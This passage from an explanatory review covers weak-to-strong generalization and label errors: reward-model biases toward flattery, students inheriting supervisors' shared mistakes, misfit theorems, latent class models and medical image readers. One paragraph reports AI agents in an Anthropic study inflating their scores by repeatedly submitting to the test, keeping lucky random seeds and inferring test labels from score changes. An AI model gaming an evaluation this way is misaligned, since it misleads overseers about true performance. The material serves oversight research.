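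Reward models can also exaggerate a preference before any search begins. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) varied the length, structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery of answers, and compared how strongly each feature influenced people and reward models. The models often relied on these features more than people did, even when the features were only modestly correlated with people's choices in the training data. Copying cannot explain this excess, because an exact copy would be no more biased than the raters.

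Whether a reward model learns an error also depends on the information it receives. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the reward models were weighted sums of scores on a list of criteria. One of them, fitted to another AI's choices, gave positive weight to sycophancy, even though the instructions that guided those choices discouraged it. A bias that depended on something missing from the criteria was harder for such a model to learn. Because each weight is visible, developers could also penalise the sycophancy weight, which made the reward model less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

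### Supervisors and students that make the same mistakes

If the student corrects its supervisor with its own knowledge, it should gain most when the two make different mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training all 12 pairings of four supervisors (1 to 3 billion parameters) and three students (7 to 9 billion) on 15 of the language tasks, using the confidence loss.

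They needed a measure of similarity that did not reward two models just for being accurate. Their measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but its chance rate is how often the two models would agree if their errors were unrelated. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full version uses the models' probabilities instead of only their final answers.

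The more similar the student was to its supervisor before training, the less it gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy, because a supervisor that is far more accurate than the student tends to be less similar to it and also has more to teach. After Goel and colleagues adjusted for the difference in accuracy, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity explained only about 12% of the remaining variation. They note that a correlation can't establish that similarity reduces the gain. Testing that would require making a model less similar to its supervisor without making it less capable.

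Before training, the students averaged 75.1% accuracy and their supervisors averaged 79.2%. Training on the supervisors' labels brought the students to 82.5% on average, compared with 86.3% for training on correct labels. These averages give a PGR of 3.3/7.1, or 0.46.

Goel and colleagues then divided the test questions by which models got them right. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and a student trained on correct labels got right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time. A student that copied every error would have scored zero. On questions that the supervisor got right and the student trained on correct labels got wrong, the supervisor's student scored 42.2%, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some of that may be luck, because training the same model twice can produce different answers to hard questions.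 The first result is more convincing, and it shows that students avoid most of their supervisors' correctable errors but keep more than a quarter of them.

Shared errors also affect AI models that judge other models' answers. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 models and found that the judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. A judge is likely to accept a mistake that it would have made itself.

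These problems may grow as models improve. Among 130 language models from a public leaderboard, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If one or more AI models replaced a human supervisor, their errors would therefore be less independent than we would expect from the number of models.

### Replications and failures

Other researchers have reproduced the basic result with models that anyone can download. EleutherAI's *weak to strong* describes consistent gains on 21 language datasets with Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B, which has about 16 times as many parameters. Most of the modifications the group tried did not help, and only a version of the confidence loss showed signs of a consistent benefit.

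The result is less dependable when the data change. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that with ordinary training the student often did worse than its supervisors when new data differed systematically from the old. Their remedy, which combines several supervisors and learns to give more weight to the more accurate ones, beat other methods by over 30% on the changed data. *Trust Functions* (2026) adds that under such changes, confident but wrong labels can disrupt the student's training entirely.

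Misleading patterns in the data cause a related failure. In one standard collection of bird photographs, most waterbirds appear in front of water, so a supervisor can come to rely on the background and mislabel a duck on land. The student sees the same backgrounds, so it can learn the error. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examined such cases in theory and with ten pairs of models, found conditions under which the student fails to beat its supervisor, and proposed a remedy. These failures are consistent with the results for long and short prompts. They also fit a common theoretical finding that a student inherits the errors it can represent, as Li and Cai (2026) summarize it in *Accuracy Is Not Value*.

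The highest published scores come from AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic on predicting people's preferences between chat answers. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. However, the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods to the test questions. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best, and some worked out individual test labels from changes in the score.

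The best method also worked on new mathematics and programming tasks, so its success did not come only from this tuning. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on programming, where it relied on much less accurate initial answers from the student.

Several of the agents' methods are designed to separate a supervisor's good labels from its bad ones. One, with a PGR of 0.75, trained the student only on the half of the labels that best fitted the student's own representation of the examples. It measured fit partly by checking whether similar examples had the same label. This should remove scattered errors, but it would tend to keep an error that the supervisor makes on every example of a certain kind, because the labels of similar examples are all wrong in the same way.

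Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, compared the supervisor's labels with the student's initial preferences to estimate when the supervisor was likely to be wrong. Wen and colleagues also tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production system, where it improved the score by half a point, a gain that could have been due to chance. The student's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels, though the researchers had collected them only in the simplest way, by asking the student to choose between two answers without reasoning first.

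## Which part of an error passes to the student

When one weak model labels every example, errors can't cancel between labelers, yet the students Burns and colleagues trained this way usually beat their supervisor. One explanation is that a student can represent only some patterns, so it keeps the part of the supervisor's error that fits those patterns and drops the rest. For numerical labels and squared error, theorists have expressed this idea in exact formulas that need only averages and squares.

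### One supervisor, two students

Suppose one reader scores the density of every mammogram in a training set. She scores bright images 2 points too high and dark ones 2 points too low. She also adds 1 point for a large breast and subtracts 1 for a small one. Half the images are bright, half the breasts are large, and brightness, size and true density are unrelated. Her error is +3, +1, −1 or −3, equally often, so her mean squared error is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5.

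The developers now standardise the brightness of all the images and train a student on a very large number of her scores. The images still show density and size, but not their original brightness. Among images with the same density and size, brightness made half of her scores 2 points too high and half 2 points too low. The student minimises squared error by predicting the mean score, so the brightness errors cancel and only the size error remains, leaving a mean squared error of 1. If the developers had instead left the brightness alone and rescaled every breast to the same size, the student would have kept the brightness error, and its mean squared error would be 4.

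The reader's 5 is the sum of 1² and 2² because her two errors are uncorrelated. The squares add as in Pythagoras's theorem, so mathematicians describe uncorrelated errors as being at right angles. The student's best fit is the projection of the labels onto what it can represent, as a lamp directly overhead projects a slanted stick's shadow onto the floor.

### The misfit result

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a general version. They call the mean squared difference between the student's outputs and the supervisor's labels the misfit, and show that

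student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

In the mammogram example, the student that cannot use brightness has a misfit of 4 and improves on the reader by 4. The student that cannot use size has a misfit of 1 and improves by 1.

The proof is short. Let *f* be the truth, *w* the supervisor's label and *s* the student's output. The supervisor's error, *w* − *f*, is the sum of *w* − *s* and *s* − *f*. Squaring this and averaging over all images gives

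E[(*w* − *f*)²] = E[(*w* − *s*)²] + E[(*s* − *f*)²] + 2E[(*w* − *s*)(*s* − *f*)].

The left side is the supervisor's error. The first two terms on the right are the misfit and the student's error, so the inequality holds unless the last term is negative. If it were negative, moving the student's outputs slightly towards the truth would bring them closer to the labels, which is impossible because the student is already as close to the labels as it can get.

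The argument requires that the student can represent the truth, that it has found the best possible fit to the labels, and that the set of functions it can represent is convex, meaning that a blend of any two functions in the set is also in the set. Without convexity, the student might not be able to move part of the way towards the truth. Weighted sums of fixed features form a convex set, so the theorem covers the common shortcut of training only the final layer of a pretrained network.

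In simulations, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain almost exactly equalled the misfit. They also tested predictions of molecules' chemical properties, such as solubility, and on one of these datasets they trained the same student separately on labels from each of eight supervisors. The supervisor with the smallest error minus misfit (0.90) also produced the best student, with an error of 1.07. Under the theorem's ideal conditions, the student's error cannot exceed the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The student's error exceeded this limit with all eight supervisors, by 0.04 to 0.17, presumably because the student could not represent the truth exactly and had limited data.

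A large misfit can mean that the student is less accurate than its supervisor. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the better one supplied the labels, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student had lost. The same thing happened without a swap when they pretrained both models on too little data. The larger network, nominally the stronger student, learned worse features than the smaller one and did worse than its supervisor.

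In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extend the result to classification with cross-entropy. They also obtain a similar result for students whose functions do not form a convex set. This result applies to a blend of several students and includes an extra error that shrinks as more students are added.

### When the student cannot represent the truth

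Li and Cai give an exact formula for a student that projects the labels onto what it can represent. Let *K* be the mean square of the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent, and *D* the mean square of the part it drops. Let *A* be the error the student would have if it learned from perfect labels. Then

supervisor's error = *K* + *D*

student's error = *A* + *K*

gain = *D* − *A*.

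The student beats its supervisor only if the error it drops is larger than the error caused by its own limitations. If *A* is 0, the formula gives the figures in the mammogram example. Li and Cai also work through a case with *A* = 2, in which the supervisor's squared error is again 5. The student beats this supervisor, with an error of 3, if it drops the larger part of the supervisor's error, but its error is 6 if it keeps that part.

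The most accurate supervisor is therefore not always the best one to learn from. Suppose one supervisor has a squared error of 4, all of which the student would drop, and another has a squared error of 1, all of which the student would keep. If the student can represent the truth, it will have no error after learning from the less accurate supervisor, but a squared error of 1 after learning from the more accurate one. Li and Cai show that when there are several supervisors, we can't always predict how well the student will do, even if we know how accurate each supervisor is and how their errors correlate.

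The formula also accounts for one of Burns and colleagues' results. In their experiment on science questions, the student could copy any of the supervisors perfectly, so *D* was zero, and the student did little better than its supervisor.

### Averaging and filtering

Averaging removes errors that readers do not share, while filtering removes errors that the student cannot fit or has not yet fitted, even if every reader makes them.

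In the mammogram example, a student that sees both brightness and size would copy the reader's whole error and have a squared error of 5. Now suppose that 50 readers divide the images at random. They all have the same habit about size, but their habits about brightness differ and average out to zero. The student's squared error falls to 1, as it did when the developers hid the brightness from it, but this time the student still sees both features and the error falls because the readers' brightness habits cancel out.

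The two mechanisms can also act together. If many readers label randomly assigned images, a student that projects their labels onto what it can represent has an error of *A* plus the mean square of the part of the shared error that it can represent. Hiring more readers would not reduce either term.

An individual error is learnable only if something in the image reveals who read it, so there are four combinations.

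| Kind of error | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, not learnable | One of 50 readers reports harmless overlaps of ribs as nodules, and his images look like everyone else's | The error nearly cancels if there are enough labels, unless the network memorises them |
| Individual, learnable | The same reader labels all the images from one hospital, whose scanner leaves a recognisable texture | The student copies his habit on that hospital's images |
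| Shared, learnable | All the readers overlook nodules behind the heart | The student overlooks them too, however many readers there are |
| Shared, not learnable | All the graders mistake specks of dust for early retinal disease, but the student's copies of the photographs are too small to show the specks | The student spreads the false alarms evenly over healthy eyes as a slightly raised probability of disease |

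In the last case, filtering removes only part of the error. Suppose 10% of photographs of healthy eyes have such specks, and graders call all of these diseased. With disease coded as 1 and no disease as 0, the graders' mean squared error on healthy eyes is 0.10. The student can't tell which photographs had specks, so it gives every healthy eye a 0.10 probability of disease. Its squared error is 0.10² = 0.01, and with a cut-off of 0.5 it raises no false alarms. The average of a shared error nearly always passes to the student, because almost any model can raise or lower all its answers by the same amount.

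Shrinking the photographs also hides the smallest signs of real disease. In the formula, this increases both *D* and *A*. Krause and colleagues' network detected early retinopathy better at the higher resolution, so hiding detail from a network is a risky way to remove readers' errors.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, connect filtering with averaging. A supervisor trained on a different sample of data would make somewhat different errors. Xu and colleagues consider all the supervisors that could have led to a given student, and show that if the student's answers match the average of those supervisors' answers, it improves on its own supervisor by the full misfit. The student can therefore avoid errors peculiar to its supervisor's training, even though it learns from only that supervisor. The result does not require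 that the student be able to represent the truth, or that the set of functions it can represent be convex. In one worked example, enlarging the student is enough to bring it close to this average.

### Other ways to improve on the labels

A student can also correct a wrong label by comparing the example with similar ones, even when the supervisor's errors are not random. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) assumes that the supervisor mislabels fewer than half the examples in each class, that correctly labelled examples have many wrongly labelled neighbours, and that the student usually gives neighbours the same answer. If this student copied a wrong label, it would also have to contradict the correct labels of the example's neighbours, so it fits the labels as a whole better by rejecting the wrong one.

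To measure how well the two groups mix, Lang and colleagues define a number *c*. Any large enough group that makes up a share *u* of the correctly labelled examples must have neighbours among more than *cu* of the wrongly labelled ones. If α is the supervisor's error rate in a class and the student always gives neighbours the same answer, then under some further conditions

student's error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 1.5*c*).

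They tested this on film reviews, using a deliberately crude rule as the supervisor. The rule labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a weighted sum of features from a pretrained language model. The table covers the reviews that the rule labelled and gives the student's worst result in five runs.

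| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rule's error rate | 11% | 33% |
| Estimated *c* | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student's disagreement with the rule | 12% | 29% |
| Student's error rate | 4% | 35% |

For negative reviews, the formula gives a limit of about 9%, which is below the rule's error rate, and the student did improve on the rule. For positive reviews, the limit is 37%, so the theory did not guarantee an improvement, and there was none. The rule gave the student no labels for reviews that contained neither word or equal numbers of both, but the student classified these too, with error rates of 16% and 29%.

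Lang and colleagues point out that a different student could have copied the rule exactly. A model that only counts words can put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It then fits every label, including the wrong ones, and learns nothing about reviews that contain neither word.

Stopping the training early can also help if the student learns the truth before it learns the supervisor's errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies artificial data in which each example contains an easy sign of its class, a hard sign or both. The supervisor can use only the easy signs, so it is right half the time on examples that have only hard ones. The student can use both kinds, and it can learn what the hard signs mean from examples that contain both, which the supervisor usually labels correctly. With plenty of data, the student reached almost no error on new examples while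 its predictions still differed from some of its training labels. When training continued until the student fitted every label, its error rate rose to nearly the supervisor's.

Regularization has a similar effect. It is any restriction that keeps a model's answers simpler or less extreme than the labels alone would make them. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) showed that a strongly regularized student can compensate for too little regularization in the supervisor. This works if the restriction suppresses more of the supervisor's error than of the truth. Li and Cai give the example of a student that halves every label. If the truth is 1 and the supervisor's label is 2, the student correctly answers 1. If the label is 1, the student answers 0.5, because the label has no error to offset the halving.

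Other theories rely on the student having different features from its supervisor. As Li and Cai summarise this work, the student inherits the supervisor's error where their features overlap and reduces it elsewhere. The student's own features must still represent the truth well. These theories are consistent with Goel and colleagues' finding that students gained more from supervisors whose mistakes were less like their own.

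### Biased supervisors

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) distinguish noisy supervisors from biased ones in *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization*. A noisy supervisor's labels are right on average, so training on enough of them leads to the truth, although it takes more labels than training on accurate ones. A biased supervisor's labels are wrong on average in a way that depends on the input, and in this framework the student can represent that error.

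Developers often keep the student close to its starting point during training. In the framework, this makes the student's answer a weighted average of the supervisor's and the starting model's. Let η be the strength of the pull towards the starting model, and let *b*ₛ² and *b*₀² be the squared biases of the supervisor and the starting model. Then

student's squared error ≥ *b*ₛ²/(1 + η)² + η²*b*₀²/(1 + η)².

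If both squared biases are 1, the right side is 1 when there is no pull and reaches its minimum, 0.5, when η = 1. The student may therefore beat both the supervisor and its own starting point, but no amount of data removes its error entirely. The full formula adds another term, which is never negative because the two biases never point in opposite directions.

The paper illustrates this with GPT-3.5 trained on pirate-style answers from a smaller model, Falcon 7B. Falcon's answers get the style right but contain mistakes, for example about which actor starred in a film. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", the trained GPT-3.5 replied in pirate style without giving any. The original GPT-3.5 had answered the question easily.

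Somerstep and colleagues propose a method called refinement, which involves showing the stronger model some of the weak answers as examples, asking it to write new answers, and training on those. GPT-3.5 copied the examples' style and named the right actor. They prove that, within their framework, refinement overcomes the limits of ordinary training.

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) later reached a less favourable conclusion in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*. They use a more general version of the framework, in which the stronger model lacks exact information about how the examples are biased. It may therefore infer the wrong task from the examples and give some of them new labels that answer that task. In this setting, neither refinement nor ordinary training is guaranteed to reach the truth, even with unlimited data. They construct a method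 that does, but describe it as an idealised procedure that may not be practical for real tasks.

### When more labels help and when they hurt

Burns and colleagues' larger students often lost accuracy as they trained on more of their supervisor's labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* shows this in an extreme case. The supervisor and the student are both weighted sums of the same *p* features and learn by the same rule, with no early stopping or regularization. If the student receives at least *p* labels, it reproduces the supervisor exactly, including its errors. With fewer labels, it can recover only part of the supervisor's answer, mostly the part that depends on the features that vary most. The student does better than the supervisor if the part it misses contains more error than truth. If all the features vary equally, the student loses the same share of both and cannot do better than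 the supervisor.

The best number of labels for the student depends on the data. In simulations with 400 features, some of which varied much more than others, the supervisor had learned from 200 noisy labels. In one setting, the student did worse than the supervisor with fewer than about 38 labels and better with more, but its advantage disappeared as the number of labels approached 400. When the supervisor's training labels were noisier, the student also did better than the supervisor with just one or two labels, then worse until it had about 29.

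In a second model, the student has its own features, and the outcome depends on whether features or labels are scarcer. If labels are scarcer, the student beats its supervisor only when the number of labels is within a certain range, and sometimes no number works. If features are scarcer and their number is suitable, the student can beat its supervisor once it has enough labels, and further labels don't remove the advantage. If both are plentiful, the student copies the supervisor exactly. The paper also cites a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding labels from the supervisor eventually removed the student's advantage.

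### Which assumptions suit image readers

Averaging requires the least of the student. Most of its conditions are about how developers divide the images among readers, and large labelling projects can meet them.

A network can filter out a shared error only if it cannot represent the error, or at least learns it late. This is doubtful for many of the errors described earlier, because they depend on image features the network can detect. Radiologists tend to miss nodules that are small, faint or next to a larger abnormality, and a network that can detect such nodules probably has enough information to learn when radiologists miss them. Training all of a network's parameters also lets it form new features to fit the labels. A network pretrained on other images, with only its final layer trained on the readers' labels, is closer to the theory and might filter out more of the shared error.

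The assumption that the network can represent the truth is reasonable for disease visible in the images it receives, but *A* is above zero for disease that leaves no trace in them.

A model can plausibly correct an isolated mistake by learning from similar cases, but this is less plausible when the disease is subtle. If a reader misses a faint nodule, the most similar images probably show other faint nodules, which readers will mostly have missed too.

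Oh and colleagues' model suggests a more promising way to learn subtle signs. Some tumours show both an obvious mass and a slight distortion of the surrounding tissue. Readers label these images correctly because of the mass, and a network could learn from them to associate the distortion with cancer. It might then recognise a tumour that shows only the distortion. But the theory requires images with both signs to be much more common than images with only the subtle one. It also assumes that the supervisor guesses on images with only the subtle sign and so labels half of them correctly, whereas readers who do not notice the distortion would call nearly all of those images healthy. Early stopping could keep the network from learning these wrong labels, but developers could not tell from the readers' labels when to stop.

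## What agreement cannot reveal, and what corrects each kind of error

Developers cannot work out from readers' labels alone how much error the readers share. Suppose three readers score a breast's density at 44, 46 and 48. If the true density is 46, their errors are −2, 0 and +2. If it is 56, their errors are −12, −10 and −8. The readers differ by the same amounts in both cases, so their disagreement measures only individual error.

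Li and Cai state this generally. If we add any amount to the truth and subtract the same amount from every supervisor's error, all the labels stay the same. The amount can vary from image to image, so readers could be right about most breasts and badly wrong about a few, yet disagree no more about those few than about the rest.

More readers and repeated readings do not remove an error that all readers share. The average of many labels is still the truth plus that error, and the labels alone do not show how much of the average is error.

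### Two worlds with the same labels

In Li and Cai's example, this missing information reverses the right decision. Each image has three features, *a*, *b* and *c*, and each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. Supervisor 1 labels each image 2*a* + *b* + *c*, and supervisor 2 labels it −2*a* + *b* − *c*. The student has access to *a* and *b* but not *c*, so it learns 2*a* + *b* from supervisor 1 and −2*a* + *b* from supervisor 2.

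The images and labels are identical in both worlds, but the truth is ½*a* + *c* in one and −½*a* − *c* in the other. The table gives the resulting mean squared errors.

| | Truth is ½*a* + *c* | Truth is −½*a* − *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student trained by supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student trained by supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weight on supervisor 1 when mixing the labels | 5/8 | 3/8 |

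Supervisor 1's student is worse than supervisor 1 in the first world and better in the second. Any rule developers use to predict which will happen will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds, even with unlimited unlabelled images. The safest mixture weights both supervisors equally, and its squared error is 0.25 higher than that of the best mixture in either world.

A trusted label comes from a source that does not share the supervisors' errors. One such label would be enough here to tell which of the two possible truths is correct, because they have opposite signs on every image.

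### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Statisticians can estimate readers' accuracy from their labels alone if they add an assumption. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced the best-known method, which they designed for errors in patients' records. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, set out the model behind it. Each image has a hidden true class, and the model assumes that readers' labels are independent once that class is fixed. The probability of the labels on one image is then

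Σₖ πₖ × θ₁(*y*₁|*k*) × θ₂(*y*₂|*k*) × …,

where πₖ is the share of images in class *k* and θⱼ(*y*ⱼ|*k*) is the probability that reader *j* gives label *y*ⱼ to an image of class *k*.

The method uses its current estimate of the readers' error rates to calculate how likely each class is for each image. It then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Readers who usually agree with the others end up with low estimated error rates and more influence over the estimated classes.

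Agreement between readers can reveal their accuracy in a simple case. Suppose half the images show disease and each reader is equally accurate on diseased and healthy images. For each reader, let *h* = 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. If the readers' errors are independent given the truth, readers 1 and 2 agree on a share (1 + *h*₁*h*₂)/2 of the images.

Suppose readers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of images, readers 1 and 3 on 66%, and readers 2 and 3 on 62%. Then *h*₁*h*₂ = 0.48, *h*₁*h*₃ = 0.32 and *h*₂*h*₃ = 0.24, so *h*₁² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64. If the readers do better than guessing, *h*₁ is 0.8 and reader 1 is right 90% of the time. Without using any correct answers, the same calculation gives 80% for reader 2 and 70% for reader 3.

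Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, derive the corresponding formulas for three tests at any disease prevalence. They add that the estimates have no basis unless the tests' errors are independent given the truth.

### When readers make the same mistakes

Readers' errors are not independent given the truth if some diseased images are harder than others for everyone. Suppose 500 of 1,000 images are healthy, 250 show plain disease and 250 show subtle disease. Every reader independently flags 90% of the plain cases, 10% of the subtle cases and 10% of the healthy images. Each reader's sensitivity is therefore 50%.

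Since the subtle cases get the same labels as healthy images, Dawid and Skene's method would estimate that 250 images show disease, 750 are healthy, and readers label 90% of each group correctly. The estimated sensitivity would be 90%, but the true sensitivity is 50%. These estimates fit the labels perfectly, however many readers and images there are, so checking the model's fit would not reveal the error.

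Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, explains why such estimates are often too favourable. The method in effect constructs the hidden classes that make the labellers' error rates as low as possible, and the real classes may fit the labels less well. Uebersax showed that the estimated error rates are no higher than the real ones if the labellers identify the hidden class at least as well as chance, and if the true class does not help to predict the labels once the hidden class is known. My example of subtle disease would meet both conditions.

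Two studies in which the truth was known show how large the difference can be. In one, 666 people took three hearing tests. In the other, researchers asked 954 graduates of the University of Maryland whether they had ever received a poor grade, using three wordings of the question, and compared the answers with the university's records.

| | False alarms, estimated from agreement | False alarms, measured | Misses, estimated from agreement | Misses, measured |
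|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing test 1 | 12.9% | 40.1% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Hearing test 2 | 13.3% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| Hearing test 3 | 31.2% | 53.7% | 10.2% | 24.9% |
| Grades, wording 1 | 2.5% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 26.2% |
| Grades, wording 2 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 45.1% | 59.0% |
| Grades, wording 3 | 3.2% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 25.0% |

A graduate who has forgotten a poor grade, or doesn't want to admit to it, will probably deny it every time. The three answers then agree, so the method treats them as correct.

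Statisticians can drop the independence assumption and model how the errors are related, but they must then choose the right kind of relation. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, show that a wrong choice can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. With only a few tests, the right and wrong models may fit the data equally well. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, which discusses tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, the models are typically very difficult to distinguish with ten tests or fewer. This is a problem for medical images, few of which get ten readings.

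Weighting readers by agreement can also work against those who are right. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated 150 annotators, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority that gave systematically different answers to some questions. As the share of such questions rose, Dawid and Skene's method, a majority vote and three later methods all became worse at recovering the minority's answers. Ivey and colleagues' method recovered most of them because it used each annotator's group membership.

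They designed it for subjective questions, where both groups may have a point. But specialists who recognise a sign that other readers have never learned would be in the same position as the minority. Recording which readers are specialists would preserve their answers but would not show whether those answers are right.

Panels of AI models have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from 2024 and 2025 to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and used the majority answer of 100 people as the reference standard. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. From the earlier formula for the variance of an average, *N* readers whose errors have correlation *c* are worth

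*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*c*)

independent readers. For the nine models, this is 2.18.

On the main set of 1,000 questions, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. A majority vote of independent models with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Dawid and Skene's method and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and independent voting, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights.

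### Scoring a model against its own readers

An error in the reference standard counts against a model that avoids it and in favor of a model that repeats it. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* (Omurtag and Fenton, 2012) describes a way to adjust measured sensitivity and specificity for an imperfect standard. The effect can be large. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the reference reading correctly marks 90 of them as ill but also marks 45 healthy patients as ill. A flawless model would flag only 90 of these 135 patients, so its measured sensitivity would be 67%, while a model that copied the reading exactly would score 100%.

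Even a large panel leaves the readers' shared errors in the standard. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the panel's majority vote would label the 50 subtle cases healthy. The same model would then get very different scores at each of its two cut-offs, depending on the standard.

| | Model that misses all subtle cases | Model that finds all subtle cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity against the truth | 75% | 100% |
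| Specificity against the truth | 100% | 100% |
| Sensitivity against the panel's vote | 100% | 100% |
| Specificity against the panel's vote | 100% | 94% |

When scored against the panel's vote, the model that copies the readers' misses appears perfect, while the better model appears to raise 50 false alarms. A developer who relied on these scores would choose the worse model.

Krause and colleagues scored three versions of their retinal network against both the retina specialists' majority vote and their adjudicated grades. For moderate or worse disease, the original network had an AUC of 0.952 against the vote and 0.942 against the adjudicated grades. With higher-resolution images, the figures were 0.978 and 0.960. The final network scored 0.986 against both. Scoring against the vote therefore understated the improvement, as it had for mild disease, although the differences are small.

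### What each remedy removes

Since the two kinds of error have different causes, a remedy that works well for one may do nothing for the other.

| Remedy | Individual error | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| More images, each labelled by one of many readers | Cancels across similar images | Remains |
| Repeated labels from the same reader | Lapses cancel, but the reader's own error remains | Remains |
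| A vote among several readers on each image | Shrinks | Remains |
| More weight for readers who predict the others' labels well | Shrinks further | Remains, and may grow if a minority is right |
| Adjudication | Mostly disappears | Shrinks if someone on the panel notices the mistake |
| Readers with better information, such as a CT scan | Remains unless several readers take part | Shrinks where the extra information exposes the mistake |
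| Patients' outcomes | Disappears | Disappears, but outcomes have errors of their own |

Extra labels on the same image are often a poor use of money for training, as the earlier mutual information calculation showed. They are more useful for test images, where each label has to be right. By Condorcet's formula, the majority vote of five independent readers who are each right 81% of the time is right about 95% of the time. *As if sand were stone* uses a different bound, which requires ten such readers, and calls even that number optimistic because real readers may not meet the bound's assumptions.

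Guan and colleagues tested the weighting of readers on retinal photographs. Their baseline network learned the average of the grades each image had received, and it misgraded 23.83% of the test images on a five-grade scale. They then built a network with 31 outputs. Thirty each predicted the grades of a different ophthalmologist who had graded at least 1,000 images, and the last predicted the grades of all the remaining doctors together. They trained each output only on images that its doctor or group had graded. Averaging the 31 predictions reduced the error to 21.86%.

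Giving each modelled doctor a separate weight reduced the error further, to 20.58%. Letting the weights vary from image to image did not help. Cleaning the labels beforehand with a method derived from Dawid and Skene's did not help either, and left the baseline's error at 23.74%.

The test labels were adjudicated grades from three retina specialists, and Guan and colleagues removed from the training data all grades by doctors who graded test images. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come from imitating the people who set the standard. But Guan and colleagues did not score the 31 modelled graders on the same images, so although the experiment shows a better way to use the graders' labels, it does not establish that the network beat the graders.

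The way the weights were chosen also limits which errors they can correct. For each training image, the program combined the predicted grades of the doctors who had not graded it, and adjusted the weights to bring the result closer to the grades the image had received. The program gave more weight to a doctor's model if it helped predict colleagues' grades. If all the other doctors overlooked the same lesions, the model of a doctor who found them would not have received more weight for it.

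The choice of standard may also have affected how large the benefit appeared. On 7,804 validation images graded by ordinary ophthalmologists and trainees, the weighted network reduced the error only from 9.71% to 9.35%. The reduction against adjudicated grades was nine times as large. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two sets contained different images and the developers had chosen the networks' settings on the validation set.

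Besides recovering missed microaneurysms, adjudication led the specialists in the study by Krause and colleagues to agree on more precise boundaries between grades, which resolved many of their disagreements. The workload was manageable because the adjudicated set used to choose the network's settings was only 0.22% the size of the training set. Krause and colleagues credit this set with a substantial improvement, but they also enlarged the training set, raised the image resolution and changed the network's design, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from the adjudicated grades.

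A panel can discuss only what the image shows. For macular edema, Krause and colleagues recommend using OCT scans to set the reference standard. A network trained on those labels could then learn signs of swelling in the photographs that graders had not known to look for. If the photographs contain no such signs, researchers can at least use the OCT labels to count the cases the network misses.

### Labels from patients

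Patients can sometimes provide the label themselves. Doctors usually grade knee arthritis by looking for damage on an X-ray, using a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. This could be because their pain has causes outside the knee, such as stress, or because the scale leaves out damage that causes pain. Adding more radiologists who use the same scale could not show which explanation is right.

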